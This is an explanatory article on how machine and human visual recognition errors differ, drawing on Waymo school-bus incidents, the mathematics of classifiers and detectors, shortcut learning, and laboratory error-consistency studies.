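# Machine and human pattern recognition: how their errors differ and what this means for navigation and targeting

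## Recognition systems, human perception and kinds of error

Pattern recognition is the task of assigning things to categories using evidence from senses or sensors, such as telling a pedestrian from a lamp post or a tank from a tractor. People do it constantly and mostly without noticing. Machines do it by computing scores from numbers, and engineers now usually fit those computations to large collections of examples. Driverless taxis, drones and some weapons act on such scores. A common objection to these uses is that machines make different kinds of errors than people do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that machines do not understand meaning or context, and so make "mistakes that a human never would". How far anyone should rely on a machine to steer a car or pick out a target depends partly on whether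 this is true, and in what sense.

### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Texas law required it to stay there. According to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo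 car, and there was no crash.

In such a scene, the software receives sensor data, the raw numbers that a camera, microphone, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) delivers before any recognition. A camera frame, for instance, is a grid of brightness values, and nothing in the grid separates the bus from the road behind it. The software has to determine from these numbers that there is a school bus, where it is and whether its signals are on, and then decide to wait.

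A classifier is a function that gives an input a score for each category in a set. For a cropped picture of the bus, it might return 0.90 for "school bus", 0.07 for "lorry" and 0.03 for "ambulance". A detector also reports where an object lies in the sensor data, for example by drawing a scored box around the bus. Training adjusts the internal numbers of both kinds of system until their outputs come close to known answers, such as the outlines people have drawn around every bus in a set of street photographs.

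Somebody must set a threshold, the score above which the system acts as if the object were present. If the threshold is 0.6, the system treats a bus that scores 0.55 against a low sun as absent. This is a miss, the failure to report an object that is there. A false alarm is a report of an object that is not there, as when a car brakes for a bus printed on a billboard. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how serious the consequences of each error are. A false alarm about a school bus may delay a car by a few seconds, whereas a weapon that fires at a tank that is not there may kill whoever is.

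Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own answer. It is calibrated if, for example, answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A system that reports 90% confidence on each of a hundred pictures of buses but gets only eighty right is overconfident. Calibration can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use, such as a blizzard for a car trained only on pictures of sunny streets. Distribution shift is harder to define for people because, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), nobody has a finite training set, only a lifetime of looking at things. The paper measures the shift by how far human accuracy falls below its level on undistorted pictures.

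A system can act wrongly even when its recognition score is right. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo explained the general fault in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release that August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users intend. Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus then sometimes computed that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road. On that account the cars had responded to the bus correctly but had wrongly predicted its movements. In Austin in January, after the repair, a person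 gave the wrong answer. The offence would have looked the same from the kerb both times, so a count of offences cannot serve as a count of recognition errors.

### Where the pattern comes from

People define the categories that these systems recognize, or at least supply the words for them. The pattern that represents a category can arise in quite different ways, though descriptions of these systems often say that the machine looks for a "predefined pattern".

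The oldest way to build a recognition system is to write a template by hand. Some loitering weapons, which are a cross between a missile and a drone, attack radars whose emissions match a preprogrammed radio-frequency signature. This signature is a simple target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon treats as marking a target. In 2019 the ICRC found that existing autonomous weapons generally used simple rules of this sort, without machine learning. The owner of a template can read exactly what it specifies, but the template matches anything that fits, even if it isn't a target.

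People train a learned system by labelling examples, without writing down what a bus looks like, and training extracts whatever regularities in the numbers separate buses from the rest. The engineers who chose the categories do not automatically know which regularities the system has learned. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a US naval journal, stress that a system with either programmed or learned patterns still gives an answer in a situation unlike any it has met before, even though there may be no known pattern that applies.

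Newer models let users describe what they want to find. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Each outline gets a score that combines an estimate of whether the object is present at all with an estimate of whether the outlined region matches the phrase. Nobody had to define "yellow school bus" as a category in advance, but the model still depends on human judgment. Its main training set pairs 5.2 million images with 4 million distinct phrases. People accepted or rejected the first outlines, and the developers used those verdicts to train AI checkers that took over much of the checking.

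Words can also be ambiguous. "Mouse" may mean the animal or the device, and people differ on whether a "mirror" includes its frame, so Carion and colleagues collected test answers from three experts and allowed more than one valid reading. Similarly, a model can find every school bus in the street without determining which ones the Texas rule covers, because the rule applies to a stopped bus that is displaying its stop signals.

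### What people bring to the task

A driver looking at the same bus can judge depth from the slight difference between the images in the two eyes. Movement also gives depth, because near things slide further across the retina than distant ones when the head shifts sideways. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Perception Based on the Interaction of Binocular Disparity and Motion Parallax*, review models of how the brain combines the two cues, the simplest of which is a weighted average. These cues give the driver an advantage over a classifier that sees one photograph, but a much smaller one over a car, which also moves and may carry several cameras and a lidar.

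Context also helps people recognise objects. The review *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* reports that people recognise a car more easily on a road than on a lake, and that they can recognise objects in a scene that they could not identify in isolation. People also use context to predict how a hidden object will look. In *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex*, Aldegheri, Gayet and Peelen (2026) showed people in a brain scanner a room with a bed or couch in it, then hid the furniture and rotated the room in steps. When the object reappeared at the angle that the room implied, viewers did slightly better on a fine judgment about it (64% correct against 60%). In a second experiment, the researchers could read the object's expected shape from activity in the visual cortex while the object was completely hidden.

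People also see what they can do in a place. According to *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior*, the human visual cortex represents whether a scene allows walking, swimming or climbing. None of the neural networks tested fully captured how people perceive this, although training on labels for these actions brought them closer. Similarly, drivers know that children get off school buses and that some of them will cross the road.

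People also miss things in plain view. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) had volunteers look for a letter T among L's with no time limit, a task in which people routinely miss 5 to 10% of visible targets. Each display appeared twice. Someone who misses 10% of targets at random should miss about 1% both times (0.1 × 0.1), whereas someone who always misses the target in certain displays should miss the same 10% again. With clear white letters on grey, repeat misses almost exactly matched the random prediction. On a noisy background that imitated a mammogram, volunteers tended to miss the same faint letters both times, and drawing a box around every letter reduced these repeat misses. For targets that are easy to see, the researchers doubt that much besides more time and attention helps.

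Unlike a person, a trained classifier ordinarily gives the same scores every time it receives the same input, whether those scores are right or wrong. A person is therefore more likely to correct a mistake by looking at the same scene again than a classifier is by processing the same frame again, although a classifier in a moving car does get a new frame many times a second. The randomness in human perception also means that two careful people will not make all the same mistakes, which limits how closely a machine can be expected to match them.

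Other human errors come from expectation. In an experiment described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people looked at road photographs for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. One in ten did not report a child running toward the road, and over half missed an adult or child standing close by, although they were looking for hazards. Expertise gives only limited protection. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes a test in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching scans for small nodules failed to perceive a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule, though most of the 20 had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard in a simulated traffic stop. Radiologists may also miss more abnormalities when abnormalities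 are rare, and haste and fatigue contribute to errors too. *The hazards of perception*, a study of a driver education course, suggests that people who knew how much they overlook might look a little longer before pulling out of a junction.

### Four senses of "different in kind"

The phrase "mistakes that a human never would" combines several claims, any of which can be true without the others. Machines could err on different inputs from humans, or give different wrong answers. They could be wrong with high confidence where no person would hesitate, or their errors could set in abruptly as conditions worsen.

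Two observers who each misread ten pictures in a hundred are equally accurate, but they may misread different pictures and so differ in what they find hard. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which is 0 when the errors overlap as much as chance predicts and 1 when they overlap completely. Xu and colleagues compared people with image classifiers on distorted photographs and found that people's errors overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's. Models trained on images together with text came closest to people overall.

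Observers who misidentify the same picture may disagree about what it shows. If one mistakes a school bus for a lorry and another mistakes it for a billboard, a self-driving car would respond very differently to the two errors. In the same experiments, observers could agree on which low-contrast pictures were hard but choose different wrong labels. Under milder distortions, however, several models' wrong answers matched people's almost as often as people's matched each other's, so some cues evidently mislead both.

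Jatho and Kroll's warning supports the claim about confidence, since a system that answers when no pattern fits may do so with a high score. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026), an article on how models read charts, lists overconfident hallucination among the failures it describes as qualitatively unlike human ones. But the comparison also needs evidence about people. The assistant in Michigan looked at a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms and denied that its signals were on, an error that might seem impossible.

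Abruptness is how suddenly performance goes from good to bad. Xu and colleagues describe human vision as not necessarily very accurate but slow to decline across many kinds of distortion, while a model may do unexpectedly well on one kind and collapse on another. Jatho and Kroll add that training a model on a particular distortion can bring it up to human level or beyond on that distortion but doesn't help with the others. A slow decline serves as a warning. A driver in thickening fog notices that the road is getting harder to read and can slow down, but when a system's accuracy drops suddenly, people may have no reason to intervene until it has already failed.

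Machine and human errors can differ in several ways, and different types of evidence bear on each. In a laboratory, researchers can show people and models the same pictures and compare which ones they misread and what answers they give instead. Deliberately altered inputs are good for exposing misplaced confidence. A crash report usually establishes what the vehicle did, but much less often the recognition scores behind it.

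Machine errors that differ from human ones are also not necessarily more frequent or more harmful. By January 2026 Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen school-bus violations in Austin. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's safety chief said human drivers had committed more than 10,000 a year, a number he said the school district had since reduced. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses too, but these figures do not show which is safer, because far more human drivers than Waymo cars meet Austin's buses. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A machine could fail less often than people and still be harder to predict.

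The harm from an error also depends on how widely it spreads. A distracted driver who passes a school bus makes that error in one vehicle, but a software defect can affect a whole fleet. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect because they ran the same software. A single update can in principle repair them all. But according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's update had worked. It did so because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

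## How sensor data becomes a label

A greyscale photograph is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, usually between 0 for black and 255 for white. A colour photograph has three such grids. Most current systems turn these numbers into a label such as "school bus" with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants are set during training.

### From pixels to scores

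Many image classifiers are built on convolution. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Suppose that a patch of dark road meets the pale side of a bus:

```
10   10   10  200  200
10   10   10  200  200
10   10   10  200  200
```

This filter responds to a change from dark to bright:

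```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

Each row of the three left-hand columns gives −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, so the total is 0. One step to the right, each row gives −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, and the three rows add up to 570. The next step also gives 570, so the output is 0, 570, 570, and the large values mark the edge. The network then adds a constant and replaces any negative result with 0, which is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). A change from bright to dark would produce −570, which would become 0, so another filter would have to detect it. The result is the same 570 whether the edge belongs to a bus, a shadow or a painted line.

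A second layer applies its own filters to the outputs of the first, so it can respond to combinations such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. If both layers use 3-by-3 filters, each output of the second layer depends on a 5-by-5 block of pixels. After many layers, an output can depend on most of the image. Engineers choose the number of layers and filters, and training sets the weights.

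The last layer produces one raw score per category, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. For raw scores s₁ to s_K, the probability of category k is

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K))

Raw scores of 3.4 for "school bus", 0.85 for "lorry" and 0 for "ambulance" have exponentials of about 29.96, 2.34 and 1, which sum to 33.30. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

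Transformers are the other main family of networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In the next step, called attention, the network computes a match score between each patch and every patch in the image, converts the match scores into weights with the softmax formula, and builds a new list for each patch as a weighted average of information from all of them. If only three patches were included, and a patch showing a red lamp scored 3 against a patch of yellow roof and 0 against two patches of sky, the roof would get a weight of 0.91 and the sky patches about 0.045 each. Attention can combine a lamp and a wheel from opposite ends of the bus in one step, which a small convolution filter can't do because it covers only neighbouring parts of the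 image.

### From scores to boxes

A detector has to do this for an unknown number of objects at unknown places. Meta's SAM 3, a model from Carion and colleagues, takes a phrase and outlines whatever matches it in an image. It uses a set of learned "object queries" that gather information from the image by attention. Each query produces a box and a yes-or-no score for whether the object in it matches the phrase, and each layer corrects the box from the previous layer.

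SAM 3 estimates whether the object is present separately from these scores, because judging presence benefits from the whole scene, while drawing a box is a local task. It then multiplies the presence estimate by each query's score. If the presence estimate is 0.9 and a query's score is 0.8, the result is 0.72, which passes the threshold of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues used in their tests. If the presence estimate is 0.5, the same box scores 0.40 and is discarded.

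A threshold that works for one detector may not work for another. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), a benchmark of detectors that take text queries, raised the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5 and found that one model, YOLO-World-v2, began to miss real objects at a lower threshold than two others did.

### Lidar and radar

Lidar produces a point cloud, a list of positions in space from which laser pulses bounced back. The points are irregular and sparse, so they do not fit the grid that convolution needs. Some detectors divide the space into small cubes called voxels, summarise the points in each, and run three-dimensional filters over the result. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) instead sorts the points into vertical columns to make a flat map seen from above, which ordinary two-dimensional convolution can process. Its detector ran 62 times a second. The final stage of such a detector outputs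 three-dimensional boxes and class probabilities (*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Lidar records a bus printed on a billboard as a flat panel, which prevents some mistakes that can occur with a camera, but a lidar detector also learns its categories from labelled examples.

Radar measures distance, direction and, through the Doppler effect, how fast something is approaching or receding. "4D" radar adds height. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a processing chain that converts the raw signal into a map of distance against speed, adds the angles, and then commonly keeps only the responses that stand out from the noise around them, leaving a sparse point cloud. This filtering happens before any learned recognition. If a child's weak echo falls below the filter's threshold, no later stage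 can recover the child from the point cloud. Engineers can instead feed the network the full grid of radar measurements, which holds more information but, according to *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026), requires much more computation.

### What training rewards

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. For one training image, this loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "school bus" and the network gave it 0.90, the loss is 0.11. If the label were instead "lorry", to which the network gave 0.07, the loss would be 2.66. Training averages the loss over a batch of images, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this average, and repeats this many times. Each image pushes up the correct label's score with a strength of 1 − p, so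 images that the network already gets right with high probability contribute little.

The loss depends only on the label and the probability, not on how the network arrived at the probability. The network can therefore lower the loss by using any feature (a measurable property of the input that helps to tell categories apart) that predicts the label in the training data. The feature may be the shape of the bus, the kind of street behind it, or a faint pattern of pixel values that people cannot see. The use of such faint patterns is one reason why tiny changes to an image can alter the network's answer.

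A shortcut feature predicts the category in the training data but fails when conditions change. Take 1,000 pictures of school buses and 1,000 of lorries. In 95% of the bus pictures the background is a residential street, and in 95% of the lorry pictures it is a motorway. A network that has learned nothing gives each label 0.5, for an average loss of ln 2 = 0.69. A network that looks only at the background can give 0.95 to the label that usually goes with it. Its average loss is

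0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.05) = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

The network has removed over two thirds of the loss using the background alone, without needing to detect a vehicle at all. Learning the vehicle's shape perfectly could still bring the loss close to 0, but the pressure to learn it has dropped. The average push toward a feature that always points to the right answer was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, about a fifth as much.

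If half of the buses in a new city travel on motorways and half of the lorries travel on residential streets, this network's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, but it still assigns 95% confidence to every answer. Its average loss is then 1.52, more than twice the loss from guessing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a small network can get stuck in roughly this way. In their artificial data, the real rule for the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is useful alone. A third input is a shortcut that usually agrees with the label. Because the shortcut is simpler, the network learns it first and exponentially fast. The loss on typical examples then becomes so small that the network hardly learns the real rule. As the number of inputs per example grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut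 holds and to 0% where it fails. This happens even with about as much training data as would be enough to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut.

The theorem holds only if exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows, so it does not cover a fixed 5%. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised model of a single neuron. In the idealised model, the shortcut can raise the score gap between the two labels to at most ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. With λ = 0.05, this limit is ln 19 = 2.94, which softmax converts into 0.95. The real rule's influence keeps growing and eventually overtakes the shortcut's. The simulated networks also learned the rule once exceptions were common enough, although they kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. In a run with 10% exceptions, however, the shortcut still dominated when training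 ended. A network trained on the bus pictures might therefore recover, but slowly and perhaps not completely.

### Backgrounds and textures in real networks

Real networks do use backgrounds to recognise objects. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) had people highlight the parts of photographs that helped them recognise the object. In a photograph of a hare, people marked almost only the head, while a vision transformer relied on background features such as grass.

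The role of texture has been more disputed. In an influential experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly named the object that matched the shape, while convolutional networks mostly named the one that matched the texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

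Two later papers undermine the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened its signal. They also note that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not agree on what the textures were. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. The usual bias score does not show this because it compares shape answers with texture answers and ignores the rest. A network that names the shape in 8% of cases and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that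 names them in 80% and 20%.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time. An older network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept only 28% when they cut the images into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small contours, while people kept 76%. Newer training methods raised the same network design to 62%. The older networks therefore relied on local shape, and much of that weakness came from how engineers had trained them. But networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, which may matter for a drone viewing roofs and fields from above.

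### Forced choice among known categories

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier with only the labels "school bus", "lorry" and "ambulance" must divide all of its probability among those three, even when the picture shows a horse-drawn carriage. *SmoothOperator* (2026) formally expresses the output as the probability of a label given that the object belongs to one of the known categories, but the classifier never computes whether the object does.

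Softmax also discards how high or low the raw scores are overall, which might have been a useful clue. Subtracting 10 from each of the three scores above gives −6.6, −9.15 and −10. One might expect scores this low for an object that resembles nothing in the training set, but the probabilities are still 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

Rejecting any answer whose highest probability is below a threshold works only if unfamiliar objects get low probabilities. They often do, but the range of possible unknown objects is too large for this to be dependable, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger negative result for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. When an input is multiplied by larger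 and larger numbers, the network eventually behaves like a linear formula. The gap between its top two scores then keeps growing, and softmax turns that growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. A threshold cannot reject these inputs, because the network assigns them high confidence even though they are far from its training data.

Pixel values have a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Classifiers can also be designed to avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues reduced the false confidence by including noise images in training and penalising confident answers to them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one suitably designed "none of these" category rules out the runaway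 confidence.

Open-vocabulary models, which accept categories as text, only partly relax the forced choice. Models such as CLIP convert an image and each of several phrases into lists of numbers and pick the phrase whose list is most similar to the image's. The user can add "horse-drawn carriage" without retraining the model, but if nobody does, the model still labels the carriage with the most similar phrase on the list, even though all of them are wrong.

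A detector that gives each phrase its own yes-or-no score can report that nothing matches, but it has to learn when to do so. Carion and colleagues trained versions of SAM 3 with and without "hard negatives", phrases for things that are absent from an image but easy to confuse with what is there. They scored how well each version judged whether a thing was present, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. Training with thirty hard negatives per image raised the score from 0.44 to 0.68. The full model scored 0.82 and people scored 0.94.

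The remaining errors matter when a machine searches for something that may not be there. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) tested robots that look for a named object among views they have already recorded. A language model working from written captions of those views correctly reported only 9% of the absent objects as absent. Checking the images with SAM 3 raised this to 68% when the detector examined every view and to 78% when it examined only a shortlist. Each extra view gives the detector another chance to raise a false alarm, and a moving car collects views continuously. In 176 of 2,799 cases in the *LexiDet-OVD* tests, rephrasing a query for an absent object changed whether one detector reported finding it.

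Open-vocabulary detectors are much better than conventional ones at finding unusual objects. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested both kinds on street scenes with computer-generated objects placed on the road. A conventional detector scored below 2.5% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and all the open-vocabulary models did far better. But these models missed objects more often in some parts of the image than in others.

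### From the objective to non-human errors

These pieces support an argument that machines will make mistakes which people would not. It has five premises.

1. Training lowers the average loss on the training data. This is true by construction.
2. The loss does not depend on which features the network uses. This holds for cross-entropy, but engineers can choose another objective. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe adding a term that penalises a network for using parts of the image other than those people highlighted. The networks' decisions then came closer to human ones.
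3. The training data contains features that predict the label but that people do not use. Grass behind hares is one, and Linsley, Feng and Serre also mention watermarks.
4. Training gives some of these features real weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar show why this happens when the shortcut is simpler than the real rule, and experiments on trained networks confirm that it happens in practice.
5. In use, some of these features stop predicting the label while the features that people use still do. Whether this occurs depends on the place and the task.

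The network will therefore sometimes give the right answer a lower score than the features a person uses would justify. It makes an error only when the misleading feature outweighs the good ones. Suppose a network has learned to use both shape and background, and their contributions to the score gap add up. A clearly visible bus on a motorway gets +4 from its shape and −2.94 from the background. The sum is 1.06, which gives a 74% probability of "school bus" and a correct answer. In fog the shape may contribute only +2. The sum is then −0.94, the probability falls to 28%, and the network labels the bus a lorry. On this account, shortcuts do the most harm when the direct evidence is already weak.

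People also rely on context, and using the background is statistically sound as long as it stays informative. The argument therefore shows only that machines may give weight to regularities that people ignore or cannot perceive, and may give familiar context more weight than people would. This helps explain which inputs machines misclassify, but explains less about which wrong labels they assign. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) does, however, link the preference for simple features to errors concentrated in a few categories.

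### Do more data and larger models remove the problem?

Raising the share of exceptions in the training data directly weakens the shortcut in the bus example. When exceptions rise from 5% to 20%, the score gap that the background can justify falls from 2.94 to 1.39, and at 50% it is 0. Ten times as many pictures with the same 95% pattern would leave the background exactly as useful as before, although the longer training may give the network time to learn the shape. Defenders of these systems can point out that the bus example describes a small, lopsided training set and that current models learn from billions of images, but the share of exceptions in those images also matters.

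*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available models trained on images with text. The hardest test used composite pictures of "urban" cars, such as sedans, and "country" cars, such as pickups. Each picture had an urban or rural background and an extra object, such as a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight combinations, and a model's score is its accuracy on its worst one. Guessing would score 50%.

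Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but had almost no advantage on the worst combination of cars. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet and 0.05 on the cars. Accuracy was more consistently correlated with training set size, at 0.59 on ImageNet and 0.41 on the cars. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 79% on the worst combination, against 54% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, although the two groups also differed in design.

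Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Scaling up lowered the worst-case score by 4.2 points on average, but the score rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. This is stronger evidence that scaling up is an unreliable way to improve the worst-case score than that it does harm. Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide to worst-case performance. Two models with 83.1% and 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively, on the worst combination of cars.

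None of those models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, and the leading multimodal models, which take images with text and answer in text, are much larger. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models on 124 misleading patterns from real images and found that even the best of them often relied on such patterns. Training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before but somewhat reduced overall performance. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model still reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases. Retraining aimed at this fault cut the rate to between 12% and 23% and made fewer than 1% of previously correct answers wrong.

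The reply is right about many particular shortcuts, especially those that somebody has identified and can break with suitable data. It is weaker as a general assurance because engineers cannot collect counterexamples to a regularity they have not noticed. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also found that shortcuts are spread through the whole network, so there is no single layer to inspect or replace. Higher accuracy does not necessarily make a network's features more human. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that among the most accurate networks, further gains came with less overlap between the image regions the networks used and those people marked. Burgert and colleagues, who measured how much accuracy survives when a cue is removed, found instead that modern training brought networks closer to people. Both findings can be true, since a network may tolerate the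 loss of the same cues as a person and still use different parts of the image.

This mathematics cannot show how often such errors occur in use. The network that uses only the background gets every exception wrong, so its error rate equals the share of exceptions. With the same loss function and weights, that rate is 5% on roads like those in the training pictures and 50% in the city where half the vehicles appear against the "wrong" background, and it would be 0.1% in a town where one vehicle in a thousand does. The test figures don't give the rate in use either, because researchers built the test pictures to separate the object from its usual surroundings and did not sample them from ordinary traffic. Finding the rate requires counting both the errors and the opportunities for error where the system operates.

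## Laboratory comparisons of human and machine vision

A network that has learned to classify pictures by grass or watermarks should sometimes fail on ones that people find easy. Psychologists and computer scientists test this by giving people and models the same pictures and comparing their answers on each one.

### A glance at a distorted picture

When people and good networks sort clear photographs into a few broad categories, both get about 96% right. That leaves too few errors to compare, so experimenters distort the pictures.

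*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports 85,120 answers collected from 90 people in a darkened room. Much later work reuses its set-up. The researchers used 17 kinds of altered picture. Twelve had distortions such as noise, blur or low contrast, many at several strengths. The other five were sketches, outlines, black silhouettes, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and images that gave one object the texture of another. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise. The participant then chose one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or aeroplane.

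The noise pattern limits feedback in the brain, the signals that later stages of visual processing send back to earlier ones. Most of the networks in the experiment pass information forward only once, so the fair comparison is with a person's first glance. The networks had learned 1,000 narrow categories, including many breeds of dog, which the experimenters grouped into the same 16. Several people saw the same pictures so that they could be compared with one another. That comparison provides a baseline for judging whether the overlap between a model and a person is large or small.

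### Counting shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to this field. They took the formula, known as Cohen's kappa (κ), from the social sciences, where it measures how far two people agree when they rate the same things:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

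Suppose that two observers each misread 20 of 100 pictures. Chance predicts that they share 20% of 20 errors, which is 4. Both are then right on 64 pictures, so the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually share 8 errors, each has 12 errors that the other avoided, and both are right on the remaining 68 pictures. The observed agreement is 0.68 + 0.08 = 0.76, and

κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

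κ would be 0 if only the 4 errors expected by chance were shared, 1 if all 20 were shared, and −0.25 if none were.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap in their errors. In the example, the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on 25 pictures and works independently on the other 75. Copying produces 5 shared errors and chance produces 3 more (75 × 0.04), for a total of 8.

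Xu and colleagues' second measure, misclassification agreement, compares the wrong answers themselves, which error consistency does not take into account. It applies the same formula to the labels that two observers chose for the pictures they both got wrong. If they gave the same wrong label on 4 of 8 shared errors, and 1 match was expected by chance, the result would be (0.5 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.43.

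### Networks that resemble one another

In the 2020 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks trained on ImageNet with ten people. On the shape–texture mixtures, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had a κ of 0.07 with people, barely above chance. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of deep learning, had a κ of 0.08, so years of gains in accuracy had not brought networks' errors any closer to people's on these images. Even CORnet-S, whose developers modelled it on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.07.

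However, the networks' errors were more alike than people's in all three experiments with altered images. The highest agreement score, 0.79, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network of a different design.

A likely reason is that the networks had learned the same shortcut features from the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this idea in 2021 and found that two networks of the same design trained on very different collections agreed less than two networks of different designs trained on the same collection. A network's errors seem to depend more on its training pictures than on its design.

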